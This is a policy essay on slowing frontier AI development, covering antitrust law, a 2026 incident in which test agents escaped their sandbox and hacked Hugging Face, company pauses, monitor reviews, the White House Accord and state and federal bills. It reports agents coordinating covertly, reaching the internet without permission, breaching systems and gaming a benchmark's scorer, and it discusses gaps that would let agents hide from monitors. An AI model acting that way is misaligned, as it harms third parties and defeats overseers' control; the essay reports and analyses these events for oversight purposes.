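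The evaluators' independence is also open to question, since Anthropic chooses them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule for outside reviewers bars the people doing a review, and their superiors, from having such family ties, but it does not mention donors. The magazine also claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says instead that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic concedes there that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

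METR can publish a warning, but it cannot stop work as Rickover could when his representatives reported a fault. Its reports could still give rival companies the evidence they need before they match each other's restraint, which is why Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any agreement on the pace of AI development.

### What antitrust law allows

A company that slows down on its own faces little antitrust risk, but an agreement between competitors to slow down is riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a joint limit on pace as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

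A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement by saying that racing is unsafe.

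The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from antitrust law. For joint research, it requires courts to weigh the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition, and partners that notify the government face ordinary rather than triple damages. This could help companies that want to develop safety tests together. Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial and thinks an agreement on the pace of development may need new legislation. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies can discuss joint limits. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would still leave companies exposed to private lawsuits.

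The American Conservative opposes the whole idea and calls it a cartel that would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers. A private agreement does carry that danger, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also find ways to keep prices high or competitors out. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a common rule, since companies would then not need to agree with each other about pace.

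## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI then halted some of its most important training, and did so again in September, both times without a government order.

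### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in.

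The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tasks may have no known solution, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where they searched for answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198. Around 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of research computers.

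Most of the agents had already found the right answers by a shortcut. But some had read online that the test also checks whether a model used the intended method, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved, that within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The agents exchanged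 more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Nearly 700 took part in the attack itself, according to a lawsuit California later filed.

Some agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. Another agent recognized that Hugging Face was off limits and stopped, but resumed after a second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A regulator who tested one agent at a time could easily have missed this, because the agent's first decision was right.

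### Seven weeks of missed warnings

An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was using the improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled later problems did not understand what this meant. California alleges that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June and that OpenAI thought the activity was a normal part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

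On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it crashed. OpenAI's security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. They then allowed the tests to resume. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert from OpenAI's own security system led to a full investigation, and on 20 July the company connected its agents to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Its August account gives no date on which it told any government.

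OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident before using them to review it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in late May the training continued even though people had seen the behavior themselves.

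### What outsiders learned, and when

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for their report and limited it to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the sighting in May, the crash on 4 July and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, so the investigators could explain how the agents behaved but not why the company had missed the warnings. On that question the public had mainly OpenAI's own report, which was frank enough to provide the headline for Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The investigators seem to have had a fairly free hand within the permitted week, since they wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those they noted.

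METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If companies would not grant it, the commenter wrote, a law should require it for incidents above a set severity. There is no obvious reason to let an AI company choose which period investigators may study, since an airline cannot do so after a crash.

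More incidents came out over the autumn. In June, OpenAI's agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August, but it was not reported until 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access. A week later the company described six more incidents, its first disclosures under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four that involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical, yet had neither found nor disclosed them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

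By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. California says the company has admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, roughly a third. The counts of organizations and incidents do not necessarily conflict, because one escape can affect several organizations.

Other companies had the same problem. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told NPR that "every major AI lab" had identified the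 same challenge. This is a fair defense against the charge that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it also strengthens the case for outside oversight, because several companies had lost control of agents in tests and the public heard of it only after a victim had gone public and the companies had searched their own records.

### What the companies stopped

The companies themselves decided on every halt in the table. Most of the training that OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

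| When, in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Until each type of work met new security rules |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause |
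| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

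OpenAI paused in August because of the break-in and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new barriers between research systems and a new monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also concluded that it needed safeguards beyond its existing framework. Its written pledge therefore prompted only part of the pause, and the company improvised much of the rest.

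On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest run but still held back some smaller experiments. Four days later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said the company would release it soon. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the most likely to do what its makers intend. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough.

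The improvement did not extend to every model. On 20 September an internal research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI contained it and five days later announced a much wider pause than the one in August. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished product probably costs a company more than delaying an experiment, so this may be the strongest evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can override its commercial plans.

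OpenAI ended its September pause and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted "11 days," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, while California counts only five, apparently starting from the announcement of the pause. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. For those 22 days, a rival or a legislator who wanted to match OpenAI's restraint could not have known from its announcements that the pause had ended.

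Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate across barriers. The company fixed these and now trains its most advanced models without internet access, on stored copies of web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as calling this "the responsible approach" given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. On the remaining danger, OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do it with effort.

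Later in the autumn, there were reports of another delay, this time to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed any link between the delay and the incidents, according to the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia.

### Self-correction or luck?

The pauses show that a developer in a race will sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models without first asking rivals to do the same. Its two main training pauses totalled 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead, although the real loss was smaller because other work continued. If a private company can choose to pause for this long, it is hard to argue that a law requiring pauses of similar length would make the United States lose the race to China. But 25 days is far short of the twelve months recommended in Gan's model for a leader acting alone.

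OpenAI also got better at noticing trouble. More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the alert that exposed the July attack, while the company says it responded to the September escape on the day it happened. It has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the system is safe, as the 1990 panel on nuclear weapons wanted.

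However, OpenAI had reasons to stop in July that would not apply to every danger. Its agents had taken over some of its research computers, so it could hardly continue working on them as before. Another company was the victim, and OpenAI was in the news. Improving security was largely compatible with moving quickly, as it often was for Rickover's reactors. A company that only suspects its next model will be dangerous has no broken system to repair and no victim to answer to. The warnings in May and June were of this weaker kind, and OpenAI did not stop in response to them.

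One reason to think luck played a part is that the agents were noisy. They crashed a service, filled a message board and wrote out their plans in words that investigators could later read. They were trying to get answers to a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything or to stay hidden once they had finished. Agents with the same access and a more harmful goal could have done far more damage. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

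A separate review by METR and Redwood supports this worry. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Only about 75% to 94% of the internal activity of OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring, as CNA reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's claim that monitors would have caught the July attack is believable for agents that made no serious effort to hide from them, but the review gives reason to doubt it for agents that did.

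The review examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has since repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the repairs. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive details, and the researchers had no right to disclose what it removed.

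On balance, OpenAI corrected itself, but it could do so because this failure was easy to notice and mostly repairable. Learning from accidents works when there are several warnings before the worst case, as it slowly did for American nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how many such chances there will be with AI, and the next model to escape may be better at hiding what it has done.

### Investigations and a lawsuit

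In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Medicare case led to a hearing in Australia. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the breach cannot have prompted it. A Senate inquiry can uncover facts but cannot order a company to stop a training run. The commission has more power over what companies do next because it can ask a court to forbid unfair or deceptive practices.

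In November OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, more access to its internal systems than the investigators had in August. Apollo will look for signs that models are secretly sabotaging work or evading controls. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

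California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September. The state says the company replied with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and did not provide the documents he requested. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Derek Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem the whole industry shares.

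The suit relies on old, general law. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an activity that endangers the community, and that the company broke a state law against unfair business practices. Much of the case may depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable," because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The sighting in May supports the state's argument. OpenAI can answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that it had tested the environment beforehand.

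The suit came four months after the attack, and a ruling will take longer, so going to court is a poor way to stop a dangerous run that is already under way. The threat of a suit could still make companies more careful in advance. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

California also had a financial reason to leave OpenAI alone. Venture capital investment in the state's AI industry reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to budget projections, that money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and a court order that would change how the company tests its models. Such an order would differ from the pauses of August and September because OpenAI could not end it by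 itself.

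## Voluntary federal oversight: pre-release review and the White House Accord

California took OpenAI to court, but the federal government has mostly asked AI companies to cooperate. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which temporarily went further by using the Defense Production Act to make developers report very large training runs, those of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. These requirements did not let officials stop a run.

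Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Days later he signed a new one, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence," and in July his administration published an action plan, "Winning the Race." In the plan, the administration described a contest for global dominance in AI and told agencies to look for rules that slowed development. It also recommended testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to control AI. The administration was therefore willing to study the dangers during a race, but it did not bring back the duty to report.

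### The review ordered in June 2026

In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model led the administration to consider mandatory pre-release review of models, according to a New York Times report described in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. On 2 June Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which made the review voluntary. In its opening section, he attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation."

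The order describes a process with three steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and the defense of military networks, decides this with a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
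3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so they end before the public gets the model. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Ninety days is about three quarters of a four-month lead, but developers could have kept using their models for research during the review. The main cost would have been lost sales, which is a weaker reason to shorten the review than losing a race to China would be.

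The review covers only part of the danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered model. A model can also escape while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July, possibly long before its planned release.

The order attaches no consequence to a bad result. Trump ruled out using it to create any licensing or approval requirement, so a company could skip the review or release a model despite an alarming assessment.

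The White House presented a draft of the detailed framework to companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration decided to keep the document private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn from them. But officials could publish the procedure, including who takes part and what counts as a failure, without revealing the questions.

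### Export controls as an off switch

Companies were cooperating before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Anthropic had much less choice. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security.

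Officials can therefore stop a release within days, without a new law. This gives companies a strong reason to volunteer for the review. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, suggests that taking part may be close to "de facto mandatory," because a company that refused could damage its reputation and draw national security scrutiny.

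But it is unclear what Anthropic did to trigger the controls. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as resulting from a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers and several business leaders, in which the government's own tests of the model seem to have mattered little. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* links the controls to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If companies do not know which result will get a model blocked, they cannot design their models to avoid it, and a president could use the same power to punish a company he dislikes. Export controls also do not stop a developer from training its next model.

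### A small agency with three names

The government's civilian experts on AI testing work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* also quotes him promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." The center still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but now it must also promote the industry. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it had the same two jobs. The center got its current name after Trump ordered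 federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

The center has had good access to models. Every major American developer has agreed to voluntary testing. By the time of the agreements SecureWorld describes, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Developers sometimes reduced a model's safeguards so testers could see what it could do.

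CAISI's resources are much weaker. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its budget at $10 million in fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer, while the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the funding gap at about eightfold. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in outside evaluation over five years, an average of $200 million a year, or twenty times CAISI's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish the center in law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year, although his bill provides only $20 million.

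The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office above the center, took over as acting director. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the administration had done so.

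In the autumn, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the center more attention and money.

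Both could happen. An agency without legal powers matters only if powerful people listen to it, and in June they apparently did not. But as long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether someone has softened a finding. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses but do not credit the American center with any. The center may have found some and reported them privately, but the public cannot check that either.

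### The four layers of the Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, was not among the signatories. The Accord's commitments fit on one page. On 3 December, the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates for carrying them out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

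| Layer | What the companies promised | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
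| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The internal controls are broader than the June review because they cover training as well as release. They also cover biological and chemical risks. It is less clear whether they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI already had monitors but did not run them on the tests in which the agents escaped. A company could nominally comply with the first layer and still make that mistake.

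The internal checking team is supposed to catch such gaps. A competent team would have asked in May why agents were reaching the internet from a test that was meant to be offline. But unlike the engineers in the Navy's submarine safety program, the team has no veto, so managers can go ahead with a training run or a launch over its objections.

The third layer is an outside auditor, whom the company chooses and hires. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but the Accord sets no common measure of how strong those controls should be, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. The December timetable adds to this problem, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be in place. The Accord also does not require anyone to publish the audit results. States have started to fill some of these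 gaps, with California setting up a way to validate AI auditors and Illinois requiring safety audits.

The board committee could be the most useful layer, since directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a warning. The auditor can also take bad news to the committee instead of to the managers responsible for it. But directors work for the company, so they have good reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the business and less reason to count the harm to everyone else. In some companies, a founder who controls most of the votes can replace the directors.

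A company that fails to do any of this faces no penalty. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. No regulator decides whether a company has complied. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the text does say it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

### Audits without a speed limit

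The Accord also leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. In his model, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0% to 53.6% even if every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, which the Accord does not require.

Better safety makes each month of fast research less dangerous, but the prize for finishing first stays the same, so the companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. With a 25% improvement in productivity, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the companies' old pace, but it falls only to 66% because they accelerate.

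The size of this response is doubtful. A company that spends 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on research has none left to serve customers. Real companies need revenue, so they would probably speed up less than the model predicts. Gan also leaves out the direct benefit of monitoring, such as noticing an escaped agent on the first day instead of after seven weeks. But he assumes that every company does the extra safety work, which nobody can enforce under the Accord. His conclusion about the law seems more reliable than the percentages. Even if Congress made all four layers compulsory, each company would still gain by moving faster than its rivals.

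The signatories have promised to "meet regularly to establish standards," so they could try to agree on a pace themselves, but that would be legally risky. Crowell & Moring warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

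The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It is also expected to examine how companies report breaches and hacks by AI, and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This could be valuable, since the public learned of many of OpenAI's incidents months late. But Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World," and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." A group with that mission may well recommend better reporting, but it would probably not recommend a limit on how fast AI is developed.

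Ferguson's position is especially awkward because his commission is investigating several AI companies while he helps lead a group meant to keep the American industry ahead.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate AI cases and serve as the Force's contact in the department. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Notification could prevent offices from duplicating work, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to discourage a case against a company they consider important to the race.

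### The defense of voluntary oversight

Supporters of this approach can point first to its speed. The companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei published his essay, when the House had almost no working days left before the election. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the review, and they had a draft to show companies a few days after the deadline. If AI is progressing as fast as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, a modest agreement this year may be more useful than a strong law in two years.

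The last of the December deadlines falls four months after the signing ceremony. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about the same length of time. Some of the pauses companies made on their own in 2026 ended before the first auditor had to be in place.

Voluntary oversight also relies on the people who know the models best. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the government struggles to recruit testers because private companies pay them much more. An agency with CAISSI's budget could not staff a control room at every frontier developer, and a bad rule written by people who do not understand the technology could waste time that researchers would otherwise spend on safety. This is a good argument for having companies build and run the controls, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether the controls are good enough. In May, OpenAI's managers misunderstood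 what its agents were doing despite the company's expertise.

Finally, a voluntary standard can be a trial run for a law. Companies learn which controls work, and Congress can then require those controls. The Navy developed its submarine standards through similar revisions, although it could enforce each version.

The American record on AI is less encouraging. In 2023 Biden obtained voluntary commitments from companies including every signatory of the Accord except xAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release. Three years later Congress had not turned those promises into a general safety law, and five of the same companies again promised the White House to let outsiders check their work.

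## Binding law: state statutes and the bills before Congress

Congress has mostly left AI safety to company promises, but three states have passed laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Two bills introduced in Congress later that month would go further than these laws, because each would let a federal official order an AI company to stop.

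### Three state laws

The state laws mostly require disclosure from frontier developers. A large developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, release a safety report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

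| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | The same group | Large frontier developers, on the California and New York pattern |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
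| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | In the millions, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The yearly audit is the main novelty in the Illinois law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from trusting companies' own documents to checking them. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). These summaries could give officials some warning about models the public has never seen.

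None of the three laws lets an official halt a training run or block a release because a model looks dangerous. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The fines are also small for these companies. A $1 million fine in California is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so paying it could be cheaper than delaying a product.

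California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that neither rule applied, which may help explain why the state sued the company under older, general laws.

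Two California bills deal with auditors, who may be lenient if they hope for more work from the same company. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, where people could report misconduct. Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have had a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. That defense would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but it could have made it harder for victims to get compensation if a certifier was too lenient.

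### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, would let the government shut down AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop its system from running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

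Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights.

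Once the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require a complete shutdown or, according to the sponsors, a slowdown. Since three of the four kinds of incident involve no injury or damage, the government could act before anyone was hurt. But it could not act on an alarming test result alone, even if the company was about to release the model.

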